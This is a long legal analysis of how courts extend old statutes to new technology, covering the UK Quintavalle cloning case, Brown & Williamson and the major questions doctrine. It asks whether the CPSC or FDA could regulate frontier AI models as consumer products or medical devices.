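Lord Bingham thought a cloned embryo was plainly the same kind of thing as a fertilised one, because the two organisms are very similar and differ mainly in how scientists make them. He cited a 1970s case in which a judge held that a tape recording was a "document" under the rules of court, since one of the main functions of a document is to provide information. This reasoning has a limit. In Lord Bingham's example, a court cannot apply an Act about dogs to cats, but it can apply it to an animal that people did not regard as a dog when the Act was passed but do now.

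It was harder to say whether the Act was restrictive or permissive, because it allowed some embryo research but restricted work that scientists had previously been free to do. Lord Bingham concluded that being faithful to the Act's purpose meant regulating activities that did not differ significantly from those it already covered.

The rule against filling gaps remained. Lord Bingham accepted that a court may not ask what Parliament would have done, but he thought it could ask whether Parliament could rationally have intended to leave cloned embryos unregulated. He concluded that Parliament could not. This standard is stricter than Lord Phillips's remark implies, because the government must show that leaving cloned embryos out would have made no sense, not just that Parliament would probably have included them. But the difference is small, since a judge answering either question has to imagine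 a Parliament that knew about cloning.

### Did the Law Lords rewrite the Act?

On the plain meaning of the words, Mr Justice Crane had the better argument. As *Applying Laws Across Time* points out, nobody claimed that "where fertilisation is complete" had changed its meaning since 1990, and the phrase could not cover an embryo that was never fertilised. If that is right, the Law Lords extended a criminal statute beyond its terms. A scientist who read the definition carefully in 2000 could reasonably have decided that cloning needed no licence. Parliament was also able to act, having just passed a cloning law in 19 days. Lord Wilberforce had urged caution with the Abortion Act because its subject was morally controversial, and so was embryo research.

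The Alliance had a second argument, which makes the ruling look less consistent. According to *Quintavalle, cloning and the Purposive Approach* (Howells, 2010), the dispute was also about whether the Act prohibited licensing the technique. In 1990 Parliament had banned scientists from replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, the closest procedure it had considered. Cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg, and the Law Lords held that the ban did not apply because an egg is not an embryo. They had interpreted the definition by its purpose but read the ban literally. An opponent could fairly reply that a Parliament that knew about cloning might have wanted to forbid it. Lord Bingham's question does not rule this out, because it shows only that Parliament would not have left cloned embryos unregulated.

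The best defence of the ruling is what would have happened without it. If Lord Wilberforce's view had prevailed in the nursing case, doctors would have had to perform the abortions themselves, and the criminal law would still have applied to everyone else. If the Alliance had won, embryos made by fertilisation would have had strict protection and cloned ones almost none, although they are the same sort of organism. It is hard to believe that any Parliament wanted that result. This is a good reason to accept the extension, even though the Law Lords' account of the four words is strained.

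Supporters of the ruling sometimes relied on a weaker argument. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* argued that it was reasonable to assume Parliament would have supported cloning embryos for research, because the Act allowed scientists to create embryos for that purpose and Parliament had recently backed stem cell research. But Lord Wilberforce said judges must not make this kind of guess.

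In 2008 the UK Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a more detailed rule. Only a "permitted embryo" may now be placed in a woman. It must be made by fertilising an egg with sperm, with no added cells and, except to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, no altered DNA. Scientists can now also grow stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, called embryo models. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* reports that lawyers currently assume these are not embryos under the Act. If they are right, the ban on placing "an embryo other than a permitted embryo" in a woman does not cover embryo models, although a clinician who tried to place one in a woman would breach professional duties.

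### How the American method differs

American judges also apply old statutes to situations that legislators did not foresee. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination at work protects gay and transgender employees, which few members of Congress in 1964 would have expected. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. Judges are much less likely to accept an agency's claim of power on the basis of a statute's purpose when the words do not support it, and under *Loper Bright* they must find the best reading for themselves. An American court would probably have read the 1990 definition as Mr Justice Crane did. But the purposive approach also has American roots. One of the authorities cited in *Quintavalle* was *Cabell v. Markham*, a 1945 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand.

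Lord Wilberforce was reluctant to extend an Act to something "different in kind or dimension" from what it already covered. His approach is similar to the major questions doctrine, but courts applying that doctrine consider how significant the claimed power is, while British courts consider how closely the new thing resembles what the Act already covers. Cloning was highly controversial politically, but the Law Lords extended the Act to cloned embryos because they were so similar to fertilised ones.

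The FDA's claim over human cloning might well have failed in a British court too. Congress wrote the drug laws to deal with medicines, and a cloned embryo is arguably a different kind of thing. The HFEA already had a statute about embryos, and the only obstacle was one phrase in the definition. *Quintavalle* would help an AI regulator in a position similar to the HFEA's. Suppose that a British statute required a licence to train frontier models but defined them as models that had completed pre-training, and a developer then found a way to build an equally capable model without that stage. A court could treat the new model as the same kind of thing. It would be much harder to extend a consumer-safety law, which normally applies from the point of sale, to cover training.

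The literal approach also has worse consequences in the United States, because Congress is slower to fill the resulting gaps in the law. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can change a statute within weeks of losing in court. Congress repeatedly failed to agree on a cloning ban.

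## Tobacco and the limits on claims to new authority

The FDA's other bold claim of the 1990s did reach the Supreme Court. In August 1996 the agency issued rules on cigarettes and smokeless tobacco, after denying since its founding that it had the power to regulate them. It relied on the part of the drug definition that covers articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body," the same part it would later apply to cloned embryos. Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued, and they won five to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000). An AI developer that challenged a product-safety agency would cite the decision, because the FDA lost even though cigarettes arguably fit the words of its statute.

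### The FDA's textual case

The FDA's findings appear in LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated copy of the opinions. Nicotine travels in the blood to the brain, where it binds to receptors and alters mood. It can stimulate, sedate and suppress appetite, and it creates a craving that another cigarette satisfies. The FDA already regulated Valium, NoDoz and weight-loss products, which have similar effects. Because cigarettes deliver nicotine in controlled amounts, the agency classed them as drug-delivery devices. It then used its powers over devices, which were more flexible than its powers over drugs.

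The companies' main reply was that a product is "intended" to affect the body only if its manufacturer advertises that effect, which they had stopped doing decades earlier. The FDA answered that everyone knew what nicotine did, that people smoked almost entirely for those effects, and that the companies designed cigarettes to provide them. In 1972 a Philip Morris scientist had urged executives to think of the cigarette "as a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine."

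The Court assumed, without deciding, that the FDA was right about "intended," and ruled against the agency on other grounds. Justice Breyer noted in dissent that the majority never denied that cigarettes fit the literal definition.

The rules themselves were fairly mild. They banned sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of customers under 27, and confined vending machines to adult-only places. Most print advertisements would have had to be black text on white unless nearly all the publication's readers were adults.

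### Why the Court refused

Justice O'Connor's majority opinion first argued that the FDA's own findings would require it to ban cigarettes if it had power over them. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug or device must be safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco products were unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. O'Connor inferred that no directions for use could make cigarettes safe. They would therefore be "misbranded" devices that nobody could lawfully sell, and they could never pass premarket review.

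To avoid having to ban cigarettes, the FDA argued that they were "safe" in the statutory sense because a ban would be worse. It said that addicted smokers would go into withdrawal and that a black market would sell them something more dangerous. O'Connor replied that the Act requires the agency to weigh a product's benefits to its user against its risks to that user, not to compare the health effects of different government policies. An agency would face the same problem if it claimed authority over frontier models under a similar statute, declared them unsafe, and then proposed to leave them on sale with conditions.

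Congress had also made clear that it wanted tobacco to stay on the market. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, which required warnings, restricted advertising and prohibited agencies from adding their own health labels. During that time, the FDA repeatedly told Congress that it had no jurisdiction over tobacco, and Congress rejected several bills that would have granted it jurisdiction. The majority concluded that Congress had in effect ratified the FDA's position.

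The CPSC had already faced a similar dispute. In the 1970s the American Public Health Association asked it to regulate cigarettes with more than 21 milligrams of tar under the Hazardous Substances Act. The CPSC thought it lacked the authority, but a district court held in 1975 that it did have it. Congress removed tobacco from the Act the next year, before the CPSC could act.

Finally, O'Connor noted that the FDA was asserting power over a significant part of the American economy. She was confident that Congress would not have delegated such a significant decision "in so cryptic a fashion." Later courts developed this passage into the major questions doctrine.

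Breyer thought the majority had misread both the statute and the history. The FDA had told Congress in the 1930s that the new definition was deliberately wide, and a broad delegation will sometimes reach things Congress did not expect. He also denied that the Act forced a ban, because the section on banning devices provides that the agency "may" start proceedings. A football helmet can offer reasonable assurance of safety, he added, even though football remains dangerous. On democratic control, he thought the public would hold the President's administration responsible for such a conspicuous decision.

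Breyer had the better argument about remedies, at least for devices, because it is odd to read a safety statute as requiring the more harmful of two responses. But he had a much harder time explaining the six tobacco statutes. Because of those statutes, a court could still have ruled for the companies even if it found that the FDA would not have to ban tobacco products.

In 2009, Congress expressly gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. The act solved the ban problem by replacing "safe and effective" with a test of whether a measure is appropriate for the protection of public health, and by forbidding the FDA to ban all cigarettes. It also let the FDA extend the law to other tobacco products by regulation, as the agency did for e-cigarettes in 2016.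 Congress can therefore provide for products it has not foreseen, but it took nine years after the ruling to pass this law.

### From tobacco to tariffs

The Court later applied this reasoning to a workplace-safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2021 OSHA issued an emergency rule on COVID-19 that covered 84 million people. According to the Network for Public Health Law, employers with at least 100 workers had to require vaccination or weekly testing, whatever their industry. The statute directs OSHA to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions," and an infectious disease that spreads among colleagues seems to make conditions less healthful.

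In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked OSHA's COVID-19 vaccine-or-test rule by six votes to three. It held that the statute covers workplace safety standards and does not extend to "broad public health measures." COVID-19 spreads at work, but also at home, in schools and at sports events. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit* quotes the Court's distinction between a risk that occurs in many workplaces and an occupational hazard. The three dissenters answered that OSHA already regulated fire and sanitation risks, which also exist outside work. The majority replied that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday." It left OSHA free to adopt targeted rules, such as rules for researchers who handle the virus or for unusually crowded workplaces.

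Five months later, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the name "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion for the first time. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The EPA had normally looked for equipment or practices that would make each plant cleaner. In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power, and it set limits that coal plants could not meet just by running more cleanly. The majority accepted that "system" could have this meaning in a dictionary sense, but held that Congress had not clearly given the EPA the power to decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. Congress had also repeatedly declined to enact similar programmes.

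The latest case involved the President's use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows him to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner, at one point reaching 145% on most Chinese goods. On 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the Act does not authorize tariffs. By then, importers had paid more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

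All six justices agreed that a power to "regulate" something does not normally include a power to tax it. The government could not identify any other federal statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion.

In Roberts's account of the doctrine, a court considers how much economic and political significance the claimed power has, whether the government has ever used the statute that way before, and how the claim fits with the rest of the law, including how Congress usually grants such powers. In some cases, such as the vaccine rule, the court also considers whether the problem belongs to the agency's usual field. If the claim looks extraordinary, the government must show clear congressional authorization, and a merely plausible reading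 of vague words is not enough. Roberts refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, so he would not apply an easier test to an agency that justified a new power over AI by the urgency of the danger.

### What the justices disagree about

The justices have at least three views of where this rule comes from. On the strictest view, an agency could have the best reading of its statute and still lose.

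Gorsuch thinks the doctrine protects the Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress. He traces it to old rules about corporations and agents. In 1786, for example, an English court considered a company of knife-makers that had seized a member's badly made forks. Parliament had given the company broad power to regulate its members, but Lord Mansfield held that a power to confiscate goods was extraordinary and had to be granted expressly. Gorsuch also argues that Congress can more easily correct a court that wrongly denies the executive a power than one that wrongly grants it. Congress can grant the denied power through ordinary legislation, but the President will probably veto a law that takes a power back.

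Barrett regards the doctrine as part of the ordinary reading of statutes. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), which struck down the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter can buy ice cream, but she should not take the children to an amusement park for two days, even though that would be fun. Barrett would look for context that makes a big delegation believable, such as park tickets the parent had left on the counter. She does not require Congress to mention the exact power. She objects to Gorsuch's version because it could lead judges to choose a worse reading of a statute to discipline Congress, and she doubts they have that authority.

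Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, rejects any special demand for clarity. She reads a statute's words in context, with some common sense about how Congress delegates. In the tariff case, she noted that the Act combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue. Gorsuch accused her of applying the major questions doctrine under another name, which she denied. In her *West Virginia* dissent, she defended broad delegations because members of Congress often know too little to regulate an issue sensibly and cannot predict how circumstances will change. Both reasons apply strongly to frontier AI.

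A domestic safety agency that claimed power over AI training should expect six justices to accept some form of the major questions doctrine, even though the doctrine did not win a majority in *Learning Resources*. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the six justices in the majority as sharply divided over it, and The Regulatory Review concludes that it now looks more tenuous. But the three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had all joined earlier decisions that used the doctrine against domestic agencies, and Kavanaugh's main objection was that it should not apply to foreign affairs.

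### Cases that agencies won

Courts do sometimes let agencies apply old statutes to new problems. In a 1968 case that Breyer cited in his tobacco dissent, the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power over cable television under a 1934 Act, although Congress could not have foreseen cable systems when it passed the Act.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the strongest precedent for interpreting broad statutory language broadly. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate "any air pollutant" from new cars that it judges may endanger public health or welfare. In 2003 the agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases, citing *Brown & Williamson* to argue that it lacked the power. The Supreme Court ruled against it 5–4. The majority held that carbon dioxide met the Act's definition because it was a substance emitted into the air. Congress might not have known about global warming,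 the majority reasoned, but it chose broad language to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. The majority distinguished the tobacco case because regulating car emissions would not lead to a ban on cars, and because Congress had passed no statutes that conflicted with the EPA's authority.

The EPA kept its power over greenhouse gases, but the Court later took away some of the most important ways of using it. In 2014 it refused to apply the same approach to a permit programme, because treating greenhouse gases as pollutants there would have required permits for millions of small sources, including schools and office buildings. *West Virginia* then limited what the EPA could order power plants to do.

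On the day it blocked OSHA's vaccine rule, the Court voted five to four in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) to allow a rule requiring vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that receive Medicare or Medicaid money. The statute let the Secretary of Health and Human Services set conditions on that money to protect patients' health and safety, and he had long used it to require infection-control programmes. The vaccination rule went further than any earlier condition, but preventing staff from infecting patients was plainly part of his job. The rule was similar to OSHA's and addressed the same disease, but it fitted its statute far better. It also applied only to organisations that had chosen to take federal money, whereas a product-safety agency would regulate AI developers whether or not they took any.

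*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) may be the most useful case on whether agencies can regulate training. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms sellers to hold licences, mark guns with serial numbers and run background checks. Companies began selling kits of unfinished parts that customers could use to build untraceable "ghost guns" at home. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule treating some kits as firearms. In a government test, someone who had never seen one popular kit before built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes.

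The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Gorsuch. He reasoned that people often name an unfinished object after what it will become, as when an author asks a friend to read her unfinished novel, and that the Act covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court needed to find only that some kits were covered. It did not decide how unfinished a kit could be and still count as a firearm.

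The decision suggests how an agency with power over finished AI models might reach unfinished ones. A pre-trained model that needs another day of fine-tuning looks like the pistol kit, while a data centre on the first day of pre-training looks more like a block of metal. But the Gun Control Act already covered firearms and things that people could easily turn into firearms. Similar wording would not help an agency whose statute did not cover the finished model.

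### The argument against an implied power over frontier models

A developer could combine these cases into an argument with five premises:

1. Deciding which frontier models companies may train and release is a power of vast economic and political significance.
2. No product-safety agency has used its statute that way before.
3. Frontier models mainly threaten the public at large, while product-safety statutes deal with narrower dangers.
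4. An agency claiming a power this significant needs clear authorization from Congress.
5. No product-safety statute clearly gives an agency control over the training and release of AI models.

The agency therefore has no such power. Arguments about past practice and the type of danger make the agency's claim look more suspicious, but a developer could win without them.

An agency could answer the point about significance by acting narrowly. Ordering one company to fix one dangerous product is ordinary work for the CPSC, even if the product contains a frontier model. Requiring permission to train any large model would be very different. But a narrow action only helps if the legal theory behind it is also narrow. The FDA's tobacco rules mostly protected teenagers, yet O'Connor still counted it against the agency that its theory would have allowed a total ban. A court would likewise ask what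 else an agency could do under its reading of the statute.

The argument against agency authority is weakest where it relies on the lack of past practice. In the tariff case, eight earlier presidents had dealt with imports under the same Act and none had used it to impose a tariff, which is good evidence of what people thought the Act meant. Frontier models have existed for only a few years, so an agency's silence about them in 1985 doesn't show how it read its statute. The tobacco companies could also cite more than 80 years of official denials of authority over tobacco, starting with the FDA's predecessor in 1914. AI developers have no such record, and Congress has not created a separate scheme for frontier models as it did for tobacco.

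The vaccine cases support the point about general dangers but also show its limits, because OSHA could still have protected workers whose jobs exposed them to unusual risk. By the same reasoning, an agency responsible for injuries to consumers could act against a model that injures its users, if its statute covers that kind of product. It would have much more trouble using that power to prevent cyberattacks on strangers or a loss of control inside a developer's own data centre, which are the dangers that make people want to regulate training.

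An agency might cite Kagan and argue that courts should not demand clear authorization at all. This argument would probably fail, given the votes in earlier cases, and it might not help much even if it succeeded. Kagan voted against the tariffs using only ordinary interpretation, and a judge who shared her approach would still ask why Congress would have put a licensing system for computer training in a law about household goods or medicines.

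The best reply to the developer is that general words in a statute can be clear, as "any air pollutant" was in *Massachusetts*, and that Congress does not have to list every future product. This could establish that a model is a product, if the statute's definition is broad enough. But the agency also needs authority for the particular action it wants to take. In the tariff case, nobody doubted that the President could regulate imports, but he lost because Congress had not given him the separate power to tax them. The power to recall a dangerous product from customers is similarly separate from the power to decide whether a company may create it, so an agency with only the recall power would need a new law to control training.

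## Whether an AI model is a consumer product or a medical device

Two American product-safety statutes come closest to covering a chatbot. The CPSC enforces the Consumer Product Safety Act, which Congress wrote for everyday goods. The FDA enforces the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whose rules on medical devices already apply to some software. To regulate a frontier model under either statute, an agency would first have to show that the model meets the statute's definition of a consumer product or medical device, which would be difficult.

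### The word "article"

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof, produced or distributed" for sale to a consumer, or for a consumer's personal use or enjoyment, at home, at school, in recreation "or otherwise." Most of this fits a chatbot. People use chatbots in all these settings, and a free chatbot qualifies as readily as a paid one because personal use is enough. The word "produced" also helps an agency that wants to act early, because an article can be a consumer product before anyone sells it. The definition excludes articles that companies do not customarily make for consumers or sell to them, so it probably excludes a model that a developer trains only for its own researchers.

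The word "article" is harder to apply to a model. Price objected to the FDA's claim that it could regulate cloning because an article, in ordinary English, is a piece of goods. A model is a file of numbers, and someone who uses a hosted model never receives even the file. The rest of the Act also suggests that it was written for physical goods. The exceptions to the definition are for things like tobacco, cars, pesticides, aircraft, boats and food. A recall notice must normally include a photograph of the product, and the Commission may order a company to alert everyone who has transported or stored it.

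The CPSC could reply that "any article" is general enough to cover things nobody foresaw, as "any air pollutant" was in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. But "article" fits a hosted chatbot less naturally than "air pollutant" fits carbon dioxide, which is plainly a substance that cars emit into the air. A court looking for the best reading would probably side with the developer. Judges in some injury lawsuits have treated chatbots as products, but they were applying tort law, not this definition.

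The CPSC has a stronger claim to authority over software inside a physical product. A talking teddy bear is an article, and the chatbot that speaks through it is arguably a component part. If faulty software made the bear's battery overheat, the CPSC could order a recall. But the order would have little effect on the model, because the toy company could comply by switching to another one and the developer could keep offering the original to everyone else.

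A court might also separate a physical object from its content, as the Act seems to do with books. Congress exempted "ordinary books" from the outside testing that other children's products need, which would have been pointless if books were not consumer products. But the exemption mostly concerns paper, ink and binding, and nothing in it suggests that the Commission may judge what a book teaches. The court in the self-hypnosis case similarly distinguished the tapes from the ideas recorded on them. Under that approach, the CPSC could regulate the machine that runs a model but not the model's answers.

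### Which injuries count

The Act defines a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness," so fraud, lost jobs and stolen data do not count. It protects "the public," not just buyers. If a model was a consumer product and helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the deaths of people who had never bought it would count.

The CPSC's current leadership reads these words narrowly. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a February speech at a toy trade fair, Feldman (2026) said the agency's mission had always concerned physical injury. He said the CPSC was "not a content regulator" and had no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm. It could act on physical harm only if a product's "physical characteristics or operation" were the proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility.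 He said going further would be a "novel expansion of the agency's mandate."

The Act's text does not fully support him. Its definition of a risk of injury includes death and serious illness and does not contain the word "physical," so it could cover suicide and severe depression. The Act's test is also whether a risk is "associated with" a product, which sounds looser than proximate cause. The agency's past practice supports him more, because courts give weight to an agency's longstanding interpretation. A future chairman who wanted to use the Act against chatbots would have to explain this speech. The FDA had to do the same when it tried to regulate tobacco, but it had denied having that authority for 80 years, which was a much bigger obstacle than one speech would be.

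AI toys are the practical test of Feldman's position. Three Democratic senators had written to him about them in January. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, cited a test showing that chatbots in toys could discuss sexually explicit topics and help children find matches and knives. The senators asked what independent testing the toys go through, how many are in circulation, and whether the CPSC needs more authority from Congress. On Feldman's reading, the sexual conversations fall outside the Act. The matches are a harder case because a burn is a physical injury and the toy would have given the directions during normal operation, although Feldman would probably call the directions content.

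Feldman gave his speech about two weeks after the senators' deadline for a reply. He described the CPSC's authority over physical injuries from AI toys as "clear and sufficient," reported no evidence that AI in toys had injured any children, and looked to industry to set standards. But injury data would probably miss most of what the senators described. Boyle, then a commissioner, took a more expansive view in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act*. She warned that society might find itself "conducting experiments on children" and thought that the agency should adapt to AI as it had to countless earlier products. In March 2026 two other senators instead asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate how Mattel and other companies market such toys, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026),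 from Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office.

### Standards, bans and inspections

The Consumer Product Safety Act has no general system of premarket approval. Unless the CPSC wrote a rule for chatbots, a developer could release a chatbot without asking the agency for permission or filing anything with it.

Writing a rule takes a long time. The Commission can begin with a notice that identifies the product and the risk and invites comments for 30 to 60 days. It then has a year to propose a rule, with an analysis of costs and benefits, and another 60 days to adopt or withdraw it, though it can extend both deadlines. Before adopting the rule, it must find that the product presents an unreasonable risk of injury, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough. If a voluntary industry standard would address the risk and companies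 would largely follow it, the Commission must rely on that standard instead. Opponents can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which will uphold it only if substantial evidence supports the Commission's findings.

The Commission can gather substantial evidence more easily for a stepladder than for a frontier model, because it can count the people who have fallen off stepladders. The worst harms people fear from frontier models have not happened, and the tests that might predict them are unreliable.

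Even a valid standard could only set performance requirements and require warnings or instructions. The CPSC could perhaps require a chatbot to refuse a set list of requests for help with poisons. It could not limit the computing power used in a training run or tell a developer how to secure its data centre, since those rules would govern how the company works, not how the product performs.

The Commission can go further and ban a product that "is being, or will be, distributed in commerce" if no feasible standard would protect the public, so it does not have to wait for a sale. Once a ban or standard is in force, nobody may "manufacture for sale" a product that violates it. If training counts as manufacturing, this is the Act's clearest route to controlling training, but it is slow and does not cover a model that the developer intends to keep for itself. The penalties also might not deter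 a large company. The Act caps civil penalties at $15 million for a related series of violations, before any adjustment for inflation, which is a small part of what a leading model costs to develop.

The CPSC's inspectors may also enter a place where a company manufactures consumer products "in connection with distribution in commerce." If training counts as manufacturing, they could inspect a data centre where a developer was training a consumer chatbot, though they would need to know what to look for.

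### The condition of the Commission

The CPSC is poorly placed to use these powers on frontier models. President Trump removed its three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *White House Nominates Karen Sessions As Commissioner* (2026), and one of the two remaining Republicans resigned that August, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner. The Act requires three commissioners for a quorum, or two for up to six months. Mondaq's *No Quorum No More* (2026) reports that, before the resignation, the last two commissioners had delegated nearly all of the agency's authority to the chairman. A company that received an order from Feldman during this period could still have argued that one commissioner cannot act as the Commission.

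Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze have since joined him. Lorenze took office on 8 September 2026, restoring the quorum, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Two of the five seats remain empty. In November the President nominated Feldman as permanent chairman and for another seven-year term as a commissioner. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) concludes that the agency's current direction will probably continue.

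The agency's small budget may shrink further. It has requested $135 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Budget Request Is for Reduction to $135 Million* (2026). It again plans for 459 staff, down from 534 in 2025 according to Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety*. The 2027 request also proposes moving the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Developing a single leading AI model can cost more than the requested budget, which would cover a year of the CPSC's work on all consumer products.

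The agency's recalls and safety warnings reached a record 542 in 2025. Lorenze told senators in June 2026 that average monthly recalls had risen by 73%, according to Mondaq's *Senate Begins Process To Approve Nominations Of Potential Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026). But former employees fear that the agency is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). Either way, examining a frontier model takes different skills from catching unsafe toys at a port. Feldman says the agency is hiring people with AI expertise, but apparently to improve its own data analysis and enforcement.

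### Medical devices and intended use

The FDA has a clearer basis for regulating software than the CPSC does. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* explains that the FDA was already regulating software under this definition before 2016. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded certain kinds of software from the definition. That exclusion would have been unnecessary if no software could be a device. The CPSC cannot make the same argument, because the definition of a consumer product does not mention software.

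FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists five kinds of software excluded from the definition of a medical device: software for administering health facilities, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping electronic medical records, transferring, storing or displaying certain medical data, and providing some kinds of clinical decision support. The lifestyle exclusion applies only if the software is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* warned that many decision-support tools could still face FDA regulation. The FDA can also regulate excluded software in certain circumstances.

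Both the device definition and the exclusions depend on what the software is "intended" for (see Shapiro and Newberger, 2017, *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone*). A company could sell the same model, with identical weights, as a general assistant, as an app for relaxing after work, or as a therapist that treats depression. The general assistant has no medical purpose, so it is not a device. The relaxation app probably falls within the lifestyle exclusion. The therapist is probably a device, because the company is offering to treat a disease.

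A general-purpose model sold without medical claims mostly falls outside the FDA's authority. The agency could object that developers know people ask chatbots about their symptoms. It made a similar argument about cigarettes, but the Supreme Court did not rule on that argument. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because people also use them for homework, code and recipes. It would be stronger if a developer advertised how well its model interprets blood tests.

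A medical claim also moves a product from the CPSC to the FDA, because the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes anything that is a device under the FDA's statute. If a therapy chatbot harms its users' mental health, the FDA can act. If a companion chatbot that makes no medical claims does the same harm, then of the two agencies only the CPSC might have jurisdiction, and its acting chairman says that psychological harm is not its job.

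### Two orders against one developer

Suppose a developer is training a general-purpose model that it plans to offer to the public as a chatbot. The training run has reached reinforcement learning, and the model has tools and internet access. An agency learns that in internal tests the model wrote malware that could disable hospital equipment. The agency orders the developer to halt the run. The developer refuses and finishes the model, and the agency orders it not to release the model to the public.

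| Question | CPSC: halt the run | CPSC: withhold the model | FDA: halt the run | FDA: withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What thing? | Unfinished weights, probably not an article | A finished chatbot, with the same problem | Not a device without a medical purpose | Not a device unless the developer sells it for a medical use |
| What act? | No sale yet, so only an imminent-hazard suit | The same before release; recall powers after it | None, because no patient has used it | Sale for a medical use |
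| Which harms? | Imminent death, serious illness or severe injury | The same before release; a substantial risk of injury after it | Harm to patients | Harm to patients |
| What order? | An injunction from a judge | An injunction before release; a CPSC order after it | A halt to tests on people, but not to computing | A refusal to authorize the medical use |

The CPSC could not issue the first order itself, because nobody has distributed the model yet. It would have to bring an imminent-hazard suit and ask a judge for the relief "necessary to protect the public." The remedies Congress listed for such suits are for products already sold, but the Act introduces them with "may include," so they are only examples. This wording does not rule out an order to stop training.

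An unfinished model is even harder to classify as an "article" than a finished one. In *VanDerStok*, the Court accepted that a kit of unfinished parts could be a firearm, but the gun statute covered weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire. Besides articles themselves, the Consumer Product Safety Act mentions only component parts, and a half-trained model is an early version of a product, not a part of one. The CPSC would also have to show that it needed to stop the training. If the danger is that criminals will use the chatbot to attack hospitals, the agency could protect the public just as well by keeping it off the market. It would need to halt training only if the training itself might kill or badly injure someone.

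The second order is more likely to succeed. A planned release date would help show that the danger is imminent, and an order against release is much closer to what the CPSC does with kettles. The developer would still argue that a chatbot is not an article, and would raise the major questions doctrine if the CPSC's theory allowed the agency to block any frontier model. If the developer released the model anyway, the CPSC could begin recall proceedings and ask a court to stop distribution in the meantime, for 30 days at a time. If a recall order also banned further manufacture for sale, the developer might have to stop retraining the same chatbot, but it could argue that a successor with new weights was a different product.

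The FDA would fail at the first question with both orders because the developer makes no medical claims. It would have a stronger case if the developer planned to sell the model as a treatment for depression. The FDA could then require authorization before sale, and refuse it if the developer had not shown that the product was safe and effective for patients. But the developer could drop the claim and release the same weights as a general assistant. The FDA would also have difficulty considering the malware in its assessment, because on Justice O'Connor's reading the assessment concerns risks to a product's user, and the hospitals are not users.

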